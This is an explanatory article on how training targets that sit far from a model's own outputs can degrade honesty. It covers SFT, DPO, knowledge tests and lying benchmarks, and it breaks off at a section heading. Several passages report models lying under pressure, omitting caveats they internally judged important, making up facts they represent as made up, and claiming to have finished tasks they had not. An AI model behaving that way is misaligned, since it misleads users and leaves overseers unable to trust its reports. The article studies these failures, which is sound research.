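# How Far Training Targets Can Sit from a Model's Own Outputs Before Honesty Degrades

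## Training targets and what honesty means here

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers turn one into an assistant in two stages. During pretraining, the first stage, they adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token as well as possible across an enormous body of mostly human writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. In the second stage, developers train it on a far smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a training target, which is a text that the training makes more likely in reply to that prompt.

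Contractors and other language models write some training targets, and the model in training can write its own. An outside writer may include information the model has no way of knowing, and many researchers worry that imitating such text teaches a model to assert things confidently without knowing them. To test this, researchers need to look carefully at what the targets contain and distinguish dishonest answers from those that are merely wrong.

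### One question, four targets

Take an invented case. A user asks when the Victorian bridge engineer Tobias Wrenfield died. Wrenfield turns up on a handful of pages in the pretraining text, and the model retains only a blurred impression. Over twenty tries it nearly always answers that Wrenfield built railway bridges, but it gives 1868 as the year of death six times, 1874 four times, 1871 once, and a scatter of other years for the rest. The true year is 1871. A developer could train the model on this question in four ways:

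- With a human demonstration. A contractor looks Wrenfield up and writes: "Tobias Wrenfield, who built railway bridges in Wales, died in 1871." That sentence becomes the target.
- With a self-revision. The model drafts an answer that gives 1868. The developer prompts the same model to criticise the draft and rewrite it, and uses the rewrite as the target. With luck it reads: "Wrenfield built railway bridges, but I'm not sure of the year of death." It might also just swap 1868 for 1874.
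- With a critique-edited output. The model drafts the same answer, and a person or another model with a reference book to hand changes 1868 to 1871 and touches nothing else.
- With an on-policy preference pair. The model answers twice, once with 1868 and once admitting that it doesn't know. A judge marks the second answer as better, and the developer trains the model to favour it over the first.

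The edited output differs from the model's own draft by one number, which is the only thing in it that the model didn't know. That number is an unknown claim, meaning a factual claim that appears in a target but that the model cannot recall consistently when asked about it directly. A target can therefore match the model's own writing almost word for word and still contain a fact the model doesn't know, so distance from the model needs more than one measure. The self-revision adds no outside facts, but nothing outside the model checks it either.

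### How the training works

A model's probability for a whole answer is a product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, start from this product, which in full runs

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

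where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\theta$ the parameters. Sampling means drawing a first token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, drawing the next, and so on. That is why twenty identical questions about Wrenfield bring back several different years. Each year arrives in the same fluent sentence, whether the model gave it a probability of 99% or 5%.

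Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the model to reproduce a target token by token. For a target $y^*$ it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

so each token adds more to the loss the less probable the model found it. Suppose the model gave "bridges" a probability of 0.9 and "1871" a probability of 0.05, and treat the year as a single token. With natural logarithms the first adds about 0.1 to the loss and the second about 3.0, nearly thirty times as much. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a claim is true, or on whether the model had any grounds for it. A surprising fact and a surprising turn of phrase count alike.

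Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that a factual target therefore shows the model how to answer (when to reply, in how much detail, in how confident a tone) and also requires particular facts. They consider SFT a poor way to teach those facts, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new association reliably and the SFT stage is small. Their training set had 3,468 examples.

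Researchers call a text on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy if anyone or anything else wrote it. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever picks the next action, which here means the next token.) This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between offline and online training, which Zhao and colleagues treat separately and define by whether the dataset stays fixed or keeps growing during training.

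The contractor's sentence about Wrenfield is plainly off-policy. The edited draft is too, strictly speaking, although the model wrote nearly all of it. The self-revision is harder to classify, because the model wrote it in response to a long prompt containing the draft, the criticism and an instruction to rewrite, but training pairs it with the question alone. Given only the question, the model might have assigned that text a very low probability.

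Once training changes a model's parameters, preference pairs sampled from it earlier no longer represent its current outputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore class preference training on a fixed dataset as usually off-policy. In a looser usage, which is handier for comparing kinds of target, a pair is on-policy if the model being trained wrote both answers, even if it has since changed.

The standard way to train on fixed pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a shortcut. The older procedure first fitted a separate reward model to human preferences. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another) to keep the model near its starting point. DPO pursues the same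 objective with a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad g_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training. Each $g$ is an answer's gain, which is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the frozen copy and negative if it has become less probable. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is tied to the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The loss falls as the preferred answer's gain rises relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this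 weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on a difference, which matters for honesty in two ways. First, the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Second, if the two answers begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly. In the Wrenfield pair, training therefore doesn't act on the shared opening about railway bridges, only on the text from the point where "died in 1868" and "I don't know the year" diverge. SFT on the better answer would have raised the probability of every token in it, including the opening.

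DPO does not guarantee that its preference pairs are on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe samples both answers from the reference model, but they observe that in practice people would like to reuse public preference datasets, whose answers may come from another model. When that model is unavailable, they fit the reference model to the preferred answers by maximum likelihood before starting DPO, which is SFT on off-policy text.

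Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model. Text sampled from the teacher is as off-policy for the student as text written by a contractor.

### Honesty, and four cases that test the definition

Honesty means asserting what one believes, with the confidence one's evidence warrants. Both parts of this definition need some adjustment to apply to a language model.

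Philosophers and engineers still dispute whether models believe anything. The probability a model assigns to a sentence can't serve as a measure of belief. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model ought to be aware of the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that the answer agrees with its answers to related questions. By that test, the model believes that Wrenfield built bridges and has no belief about the year Wrenfield died.

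"Evidence" is harder to define. For a model that answers from memory, the nearest equivalent is probably how consistently it recalls the claim when a question is repeated or reworded.

Honesty in this sense overlaps with accuracy, calibration and abstention but is not the same as any of them. Accuracy is how well a claim matches the world. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it applies to a large set of answers rather than a single one. Abstention is saying "I don't know" or declining to answer.

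Suppose the user gets the one sample in twenty that gives 1871, the correct date. The answer is accurate, but it is still a failure of honesty, because a flat statement conveys a certainty that nothing in the model supported, and almost any other sample would have stated a different year in the same words.

Suppose instead that a misprint was copied across several pretraining pages, and the model answers 1868 however the user words the question. That answer is false but honest. Correcting it requires a better source, and training the model to be more candid would not help.

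A third model recalls 1871 without fail and replies "I don't know." This is a false report on the model's own memory, though abstention usually passes for modesty. Refusing to discuss Wrenfield would be unhelpful but not false. Some answers fall between the two because every sentence is true but something important is missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes such cases. Its evaluators used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into English, and found transcripts in which the model internally treated a caveat as important and then left it out. The transcripts were mostly ones that monitoring had already flagged, from an early snapshot of the model, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

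Hedging can also be uninformative. A model that has learned the style of cautious writers may put "I believe, though I could be mistaken" before both Wrenfield's dates and the capital of France. The phrase sounds humble, but if the model attaches it to every answer, readers can't use it to tell which answers to check.

### What the usual measures capture and miss

Long answers mix true and false statements, so evaluators commonly split each answer into small "atomic" claims, check each claim against a reference such as Wikipedia, and report the share the reference supports. This measures the accuracy of each claim regardless of what the model believed, so a lucky guess of 1871 earns full credit and a sincere answer of 1868 counts as an error. Splitting also tends to remove hedges, so "perhaps 1868" and "1868" become the same claim.

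FActScore averages the share of supported claims over answers, so the score depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, which means a model that refused every request would score 100. In one test, they asked models for short biographies of 500 people. After ordinary SFT, a model refused 4 times and scored 34.1. After SFT on targets with the unknown claims removed, the same base model refused 252 times and scored 76.4. Those refusals contribute about 50 points. Working backwards from the published figures, the second model's 248 actual biographies averaged roughly 52% supported, against about 34% for the first model's 496. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the rise in the overall score, and part of it may come from declining the hardest names. The number of supported claims also fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker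 and colleagues describe the gain as a more conservative response policy.

Calibration measures need a number for confidence. Evaluators take it from the token probabilities, from a percentage that the model states, or from the agreement among repeated samples, and these can differ widely for the same answer. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the differences:

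$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

with $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$. Consider a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to everything. Its ECE is zero, a perfect score for hedging as mere style. The overconfidence gap is simpler still, usually average confidence minus accuracy: a model that claims 90% and gets 60% right has a gap of 30 points. Because the gap has a sign, timidity on easy questions can cancel bluster on hard ones. And when the confidence comes from token probabilities, a good score says little about the prose. The model can assign 5% to a year, quite correctly, and print it in a sentence with no trace of doubt.

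Refusal precision is the share of a model's refusals that fall on questions it could not have answered correctly. Refusal recall is the share of such questions that it refuses. If a model can't correctly answer 40 of 100 questions, and it refuses 30, including 24 of those 40, its precision is 80% and its recall is 60%. Low precision suggests that the model is withholding knowledge, and low recall suggests that it is guessing, so the two measures together are more informative than a refusal rate. But both require first deciding which questions the model could have answered, and neither accounts for partial answers that mark the doubtful part, which are often the best replies.

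Some tests combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer without web search, has a net score of correct minus incorrect answers, with abstentions counted as zero. A guess with probability $p$ of being right adds $2p-1$ to the score on average, so a model raises its expected score by flatly asserting anything it is 51% sure of. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers, so its net score is about the same. A model's rank can also differ widely between the separate components. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, Claude Fable 5 ranked first of all the models tested on factual recall but 15th on the rate at which models avoid answering wrongly when they could have declined.

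All of these measures compare a model's answers with the facts, or its confidence with how often it is right. Detecting a lie requires comparing what a model asserts with what it believes, which none of them does. Most experiments on training targets rely on these measures, so most of the evidence concerns hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) or calibration. An increase in false claims after SFT matters, but it does not show that the model has begun to lie.

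The best-known test of lying is MASK, from Ren and colleagues. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it. Each of their 1,500 examples centres on a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in a given year. One prompt pressures the model to misstate it, for instance by casting the model as a publicist with something to hide. The model also answers the question three times under neutral prompts, and for yes-or-no propositions it answers two related questions as a check on consistency. A judge model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the position under pressure with the neutral one. On a sample of 150 examples, hand labels agreed with this pipeline 86.4% of the time.

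Here is how two measures would treat the Wrenfield answers, supposing that each had come up under MASK's kind of pressure:

| Answer | Honest? | FActScore, with refusals as supported | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871, by a lucky guess | No | Supported | No belief, so no lie |
| 1868, believed | Yes | Unsupported | Honest |
| "I don't know", from a model that knows | No | Fully supported | Evasive, so no lie |

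The first row matters most for the study of training targets. Imitation might teach a model the fault of guessing confidently, but MASK excludes such guesses by design because a model with no stable belief has nothing to contradict. The last row reflects the choice to count lies of omission as evasion, which the benchmark's team acknowledge in a LessWrong post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*.

These choices also affect the scores. In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found lying rates as high as 63.0%, for Grok 2. They also found that models trained with more computation were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 private examples, is now 96.28. The score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count toward it. According to the leaderboard's notes, these make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses.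 If that range holds for the top model, perhaps 61 to 71% of its responses are honest. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* rightly criticizes this scoring, because a model could raise its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

People can also disagree about what counts as a lie. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives that model 95.4% on MASK. Mythos 5.1 does worse than the Claude models released since then, and Anthropic attributes the drop to system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that ask for things like an argument that the moon landing was fake. The model's reasoning identifies the claim as false and the request as low-harm, and the model then complies. One could call that lying or ghostwriting. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* takes the second view and uses a "rectified" MASK that excludes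 obvious role-play, on which Grok 4.5 is dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.90%. These rates aren't comparable with ordinary MASK scores. Anthropic's automated audit, in which other models probe Mythos 5.1 across thousands of scenarios, found it somewhat more honest than earlier models and less prone to claim that it had finished tasks it hadn't. Its net score for factual recall barely changed.

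The line between guessing and lying is not perfectly clear either. Anthropic's activation-reading tool turned up a pattern that the evaluators call "fabrication awareness", in which the model makes something up and its internal state represents it as made up. If that reading is right, some of what researchers count as hallucination is closer to lying than the usual definitions allow, and counting false claims cannot separate the two.

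## Four ways a target can be far from the model

A training target can be far from a model in four ways. The model may assign the text a low probability. The text may differ a lot from the model's own draft. The text may contain claims that the model can't recall. And its writer may have seen evidence that the model will not have when a user asks the question. Honesty concerns are mainly about missing knowledge and evidence, but probability and difference from the draft are much easier to compute, so researchers often measure those instead.

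### Defining the distances

The improbability of a single target is its surprisal, $s(y)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the loss that SFT minimises. Surprisal is measured in nats, so a token with probability 0.61 adds 0.5 nats and one with probability 0.0009 adds 7.

For a whole supply of targets, one can compare the writer's distribution over answers, $q$, with the model's. The average surprisal splits into two parts:

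$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s(y)]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how much the writer's own answers vary, and the KL divergence measures how far the writer is from the model. If the model writes its own targets, the KL divergence is zero but the entropy remains. If the twenty answers about Wrenfield's death are the model's exact distribution, and the nine scattered years are all different, a year sampled from the model has an average surprisal of about 2.2 nats, so some surprisal is normal even in purely on-policy text.

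Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's draft into the target. It depends on which draft the model sampled, so the same target may be one edit from one draft and twenty from another.

Knowledge distance is the share of a target's factual claims that the model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues put it at about 21% of the claims that require factual knowledge in one set of crowd-written answers, for a 4-billion-parameter model. The share can mislead when targets differ in length, because one unknown claim is 2% of a fifty-claim essay but 50% of a two-claim answer.

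Evidence distance is how much the writer saw that the model will not see. It has no agreed unit. One candidate is the rise in the target's log-probability when the model gets to read the writer's extra material $z$:

$$e(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio inside this logarithm to compare a model that can see an expert's answer with the same model given only the question. But reading a reference changes a model's style as well as its facts. The paper cites a finding from OPSD, a training method that makes the same comparison token by token. There, stylistic tokens contributed 6 to 15 times as much KL divergence as mathematical ones.

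### Close by one measure, far by another

Suppose that Wrenfield was born in 1809 and that, because of a misprint, the model always answers 1807. An editor who corrects the draft changes one digit and puts an unknown claim into a target that had none. Compare that with some other possible targets:

| Target | Surprisal | Edits to the model's draft | Unknown claims | Evidence the model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
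| "The heid toun o France is Paris" | High | Many | None | None |
| Wrenfield's birth, corrected to 1809 | High on one token | One digit | One | A reference book |
| The model's own guess that Wrenfield died in 1868 | Low | None | One | None |
| "Paris is the capital of France", checked in an atlas | Low | None | None | An atlas |

The guess about 1868 is easy to overlook because it is on-policy by any definition, but it counts as an unknown claim because the model can't recall it consistently. Becker and colleagues point out that when a method replaces human answers with the model's own, a draft can contain hallucinations, and even the claims the model recalls reliably may be false.

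Adding up surprisal can also rank targets in the wrong order. An expert's explanation of familiar facts in a slightly unusual style might have 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each, for a total of 50 nats. A lightly corrected draft of the model's own might have 99 tokens at 0.2 nats and one unknown name at 7 nats, for a total of 26.8 nats. The target with the unknown fact looks closer because its total is 46% lower. Averaging per token gives the same ranking, since both targets have 100 tokens. For the totals to match, the name would need a surprisal of 30.2 nats, which is a probability of about one in 13 trillion.

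Looking for the most surprising token would catch the unknown name, but it would also catch "heid", because surprisal doesn't distinguish unfamiliar facts from unusual wording.

This limits what one can infer from perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model revises its own failed answers while it can see a reference, the successful revisions have lower perplexity under the original model than the expert answers do, which is good evidence that the revisions resemble the model's own writing. But in the example above, the draft with the unknown name has a lower perplexity (1.31) than the expert's target (1.65), so low perplexity is no evidence that a text contains only what the model knows.

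### What a model cannot produce

Whether a model produces something depends on the prompt and the number of attempts, so the common description of dangerous targets as having content the model "cannot itself produce" is vague.

An answer's absence from a model's samples puts only a rough upper limit on its probability, and that limit depends on the number of samples. An answer with a 5% chance per sample will be absent from twenty samples 36% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance will be absent from a thousand samples 37% of the time.

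It doesn't show that the model lacks the information, either. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. For 56% of them, every sampled answer was wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the list and scored all the candidates with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. In 9% of questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

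They define knowledge relative to a scoring method $S$. For one question, it is the share of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ that the method puts in the right order:

$$K=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{I}\bigl[S(a)>S(\tilde a)\bigr]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of such pairs and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal activations beats every score based on its output probabilities. The probe beat the best of three output-based scores by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

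One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When the researchers asked the model whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 98%, but it did the same for "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked all the right answers above all the wrong ones. Training on the target "Volvo Buses" may therefore bring out something already stored in the model rather than add a new fact. Still, picking the right answer from a list is easier than recalling it, and a user who asks about the bus will probably still get the answer "BMW".

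*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates storage from recall without looking inside the model, so its method also works on private models. The paper says a model encodes a fact if it usually gets the fact right after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. The model knows the fact only if, without the passage, it usually answers each of four questions correctly. The questions cover two directions, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", with two wordings for each. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts. Without thinking first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

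Rewording the questions made no significant difference to overall performance in any of 104 statistical tests, though a model may still recall a particular fact under one wording and not another. Reversing the order of the source text in the question lowered GPT-5's recall of facts it had encoded from 82.9% to 74%. Rarity had a larger effect, with Gemini-3-Pro recalling 84.6% of encoded facts from popular pages but 63.3% of those from obscure ones.

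When models such as these reasoned step by step, they recalled 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly. A model can therefore reach some claims only if it reasons before answering. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in pretraining, so models probably encode a smaller share of facts that appear in only a few places.

### Where studies draw the line

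An experiment on unknown claims needs a rule for sorting them. The most influential one is SLiCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge, from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to a pretrained model after ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the greedy answer, which the model builds by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 random samples. That makes 170 answers per question, which sort the questions into four categories:

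| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | 95.0–98.7% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% | 52.9–69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but some sample is | 17% | 6.5–14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer correct | 36% | 0.4–1.8% |

As a check on the labels, the last column gives the range of accuracy on each category's test questions for five models. The team fine-tuned these models on different mixtures of other questions and stopped each at its best point. The Unknown label holds up well because the models could answer hardly any of these questions. The study also groups the three upper categories as "Known", but WeaklyKnown is a doubtful member because one correct sample in 160 is enough for a question to qualify. If the samples were independent, a question that the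 model had a 1% chance of guessing right on each sample would qualify 80% of the time.

SLiCK has the opposite problem with hidden knowledge. It would very likely classify the Volvo answer as Unknown even though the model's activations favour it. It also doesn't distinguish a model that has no idea when Wrenfield died from one that firmly believes a misprint, since neither ever answers 1871. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the borderline cases by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. This gives a cleaner contrast but leaves out partly known questions, which made up 40% of those in the earlier study.

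SLiCK needs short questions with one right answer. For longer targets, Becker and colleagues split a human answer into claims and test whether the base model can recall each one consistently. A second model writes five questions per claim, the base model answers each question twice, and the second model judges whether the answers support or contradict the claim. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

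If the ten answers are independent and each either supports or contradicts the claim, the rule passes about half of the claims that the model gets right in 71% of answers. It passes about 10% of the claims that the model gets right only half the time, as it would by guessing, so it is fairly strict about guesses. A question can give the answer away, so the rule requires more than one supported question. A question can also be so vague that a correct answer seems to contradict the claim, so the rule tolerates two contradictions. Because the rule checks claims against the model's answers rather than the facts, it passes any misconception that the human writer and the model share.

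A method that takes less compute skips the questions and keeps a claim if the model gives it a high enough probability in context. Becker and colleagues tested such a filter, called UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, and note that its score is sensitive to phrasing and position. The filter could discard a familiar fact because it is written in Scots, or keep a claim only because earlier sentences make it easy to guess, such as Wrenfield's nationality after a line about bridges in Wales.

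For preference training of models that describe images, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold $\epsilon$, whoever wrote it. Taken literally, this rule penalises length. A 100-token answer at 0.5 nats per token has a probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> even if the model wrote it, so a usable threshold would have to apply per token. The rule also doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer, so it would accept the guess of 1868, which comes up 30% of the time.

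Yang and colleagues want the threshold because they think DPO can't teach answers whose probability starts near zero. A small first step multiplies a tiny probability many times over, which counts as a large gain under the loss, so further updates shrink while the answer is still too rare to appear in practice. They also argue that the KL penalty becomes infinite as the reference probability goes to zero, so no model trained toward this objective could learn such an answer. That is too strong for real models, which give every text some probability. Raising an answer from one in ten billion to one in two adds about 11 nats of KL divergence, a large penalty that still leaves the answer possible to learn.

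### KL divergence as a predictor

The best evidence that any of these distances predicts damage comes from research on forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, either with SFT on answers from outside or with reinforcement learning on its own samples. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The amount of forgetting tracked

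$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\bigr]$$

the divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained one, averaged over prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2=0.71$). In a small image-recognition network, where the team could run hundreds of trials per method, it accounted for 96%. Changes in the network's weights accounted for at most 58%.

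Two further experiments address whether a target's origin matters in itself. In the small network, several labels counted as correct for each image, so the researchers could calculate which fully correct labelling was closest to the original network. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, training on the model's own correct samples worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a preference method that used outside answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Staying close to the original model protected old abilities, and using on-policy data is one way to do that.

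Shenfeld and colleagues, however, measure how far training moved a model, not how far a target was from it beforehand. They also don't explain why the movement does damage, and later results don't all fit. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that retained more than its SFT counterpart despite a larger KL divergence. In *PG-SFT* (2026), a penalty cut the divergence from 0.0732 to 0.0431 without improving retention of earlier capabilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows in a simplified simulation that SFT can forget less than reinforcement learning if the original distribution has a single peak. The order reverses with several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

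Nobody seems to have fitted a similar curve for honesty. Shenfeld and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only as one of six benchmarks of earlier ability. There is also reason to doubt that one curve would be enough, because an overconfident model has to diverge widely from its starting point on some questions to become more honest. For example, to teach a model to admit that it doesn't know when Wrenfield died, a developer has to move probability from a spread of years to a sentence that the model almost never wrote.

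Some results suggest a link between drift and reliability. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that weighting training examples by how well the model knows them improved its expression of uncertainty and caused less drift than SFT. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) finds that a method designed to limit forgetting also better preserves truthfulness and calibrated confidence. Both methods changed drift and reliability together, so neither result shows that the smaller drift caused the improvement.

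The closest analogue to the forgetting curve concerns false answers rather than confidence. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, and checked whether a keyword from the text leaked into unrelated answers. After a model learned a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, it began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The keyword's probability in its passage before training was the best predictor of leakage, ahead of the loss on the whole text. Leakage was slight when that probability was above about one in a thousand (a surprisal of 6.9 nats) and common when it was below. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, so the rarity of the word can't explain the pattern. This supports looking at single tokens rather than totals, as in the example with the unknown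 name. But many of the passages were absurd or false by design, so the study measures the effect of surprise in general, not of missing knowledge specifically.

When Kaplan and colleagues penalised drift in a model's outputs during SFT on unknown facts, the loss of previously correct answers fell from about 15 percentage points to 2, as the work on KL divergence would suggest. They also have evidence that surprising answers aren't enough to cause forgetting. They taught models invented facts about places, some with realistic names and others with random codes for names. The realistic names caused heavy forgetting as the number of facts grew, while the codes caused almost none, even with a million facts. The model had no basis for the answers in either case, so the share of unknown claims can't explain the difference, and the improbability of the answers probably can't either.

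## The argument that far targets teach confident guessing

Forgetting costs a model answers it used to have. Unknown claims in the targets might also do harm on questions the model never could answer, by teaching it to guess in a confident voice. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made this argument in December 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. (Behaviour cloning means training on an expert's demonstrations, which for a language model is SFT.) John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of it in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, which the technology news site The Decoder summarised. In the same month Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out Schulman's reasoning at greater length. Put together, the argument runs:

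1. The writer of a target knows things that the model does not.
2. The writer can't see what the model knows, so known and unknown claims sit side by side in the training set with nothing to tell them apart.
3. SFT makes the assertion more likely in both cases.
4. The habit of asserting carries over to new questions, while the particular facts do not.
5. Faced with a new question it can't answer, the model therefore guesses, in the tone of someone who has looked the answer up.

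Schulman's example is the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text covered the film, SFT teaches the model to report what it knows. If not, SFT teaches it to answer without knowing. The target is correct either way, so one reader of Goldberg's essay asked how true answers could teach a model to lie. The false statements come later, when the model answers other questions without knowing the answers.

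### Gao's derivation

Suppose that a text $x$ depends on information $h$ that its writer had and the model lacks. (Here $x$ is the text itself, not the prompt.) By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

A perfect imitator has to reproduce the left-hand side. The right-hand side gives the same distribution of texts by drawing a value of $h$ from the model's prior $P(h)$ over the missing information, then writing what the writer would have written knowing that value. A perfect imitator therefore behaves exactly as if it had guessed the missing information and then treated the guess as something it had observed.

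In the Wrenfield case, $h$ is the year printed in the contractor's reference book. The contractor would state that year without hedging, whatever it was, so the imitator writes "died in 1868" 30% of the time, "died in 1874" 20% of the time, and so on. The imitator never writes "I'm not sure", because the contractor would not have written that for any year.

The imitator's token probabilities may still be perfectly calibrated. The miscalibration that Gao's title refers to is in the imitator's words, which express the confidence of the original writer instead of the model's.

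The model may lack a skill or a line of reasoning rather than a fact. Gao describes a person who is better than the model at mental arithmetic and can use a calculator for a small penalty. Both see the same digits, but a model that imitates this person will use the calculator too rarely. The same problem would arise with a contractor who reasons for ten minutes and writes down only the conclusion.

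### One hundred questions

Suppose a writer faces 100 factual questions, answers 95 correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 5. The model knows the answers to 60 of the 95 and to none of the 5. If it perfectly imitates when the writer answers and when the writer abstains, it also answers 95 questions, and 35 of those answers are guesses. If a fifth of the guesses are right, the other 28 are confident falsehoods.

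| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| The model, imitating the writer | 67 | 28 | 5 |
| The model, answering only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The imitator abstains on 5% of questions because the writer didn't know the answers to 5%. The imitator itself lacks the knowledge to answer 40%, but this doesn't affect how often it abstains. On a test that counts only right answers, it would score 67, while a model that abstained on that whole 40% would score 60. Subtracting wrong answers would lower the imitator's score to 39 and leave the other model's at 60.

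This version assumes the model can recognise the five questions that would stump the writer. If it can't, the best imitation is to abstain on a random 5% of all questions, so the user learns nothing from its refusals. On average, the model then declines 3 questions it could have answered, guesses at 38 others and gets about 30 of those wrong.

### The imitation gap

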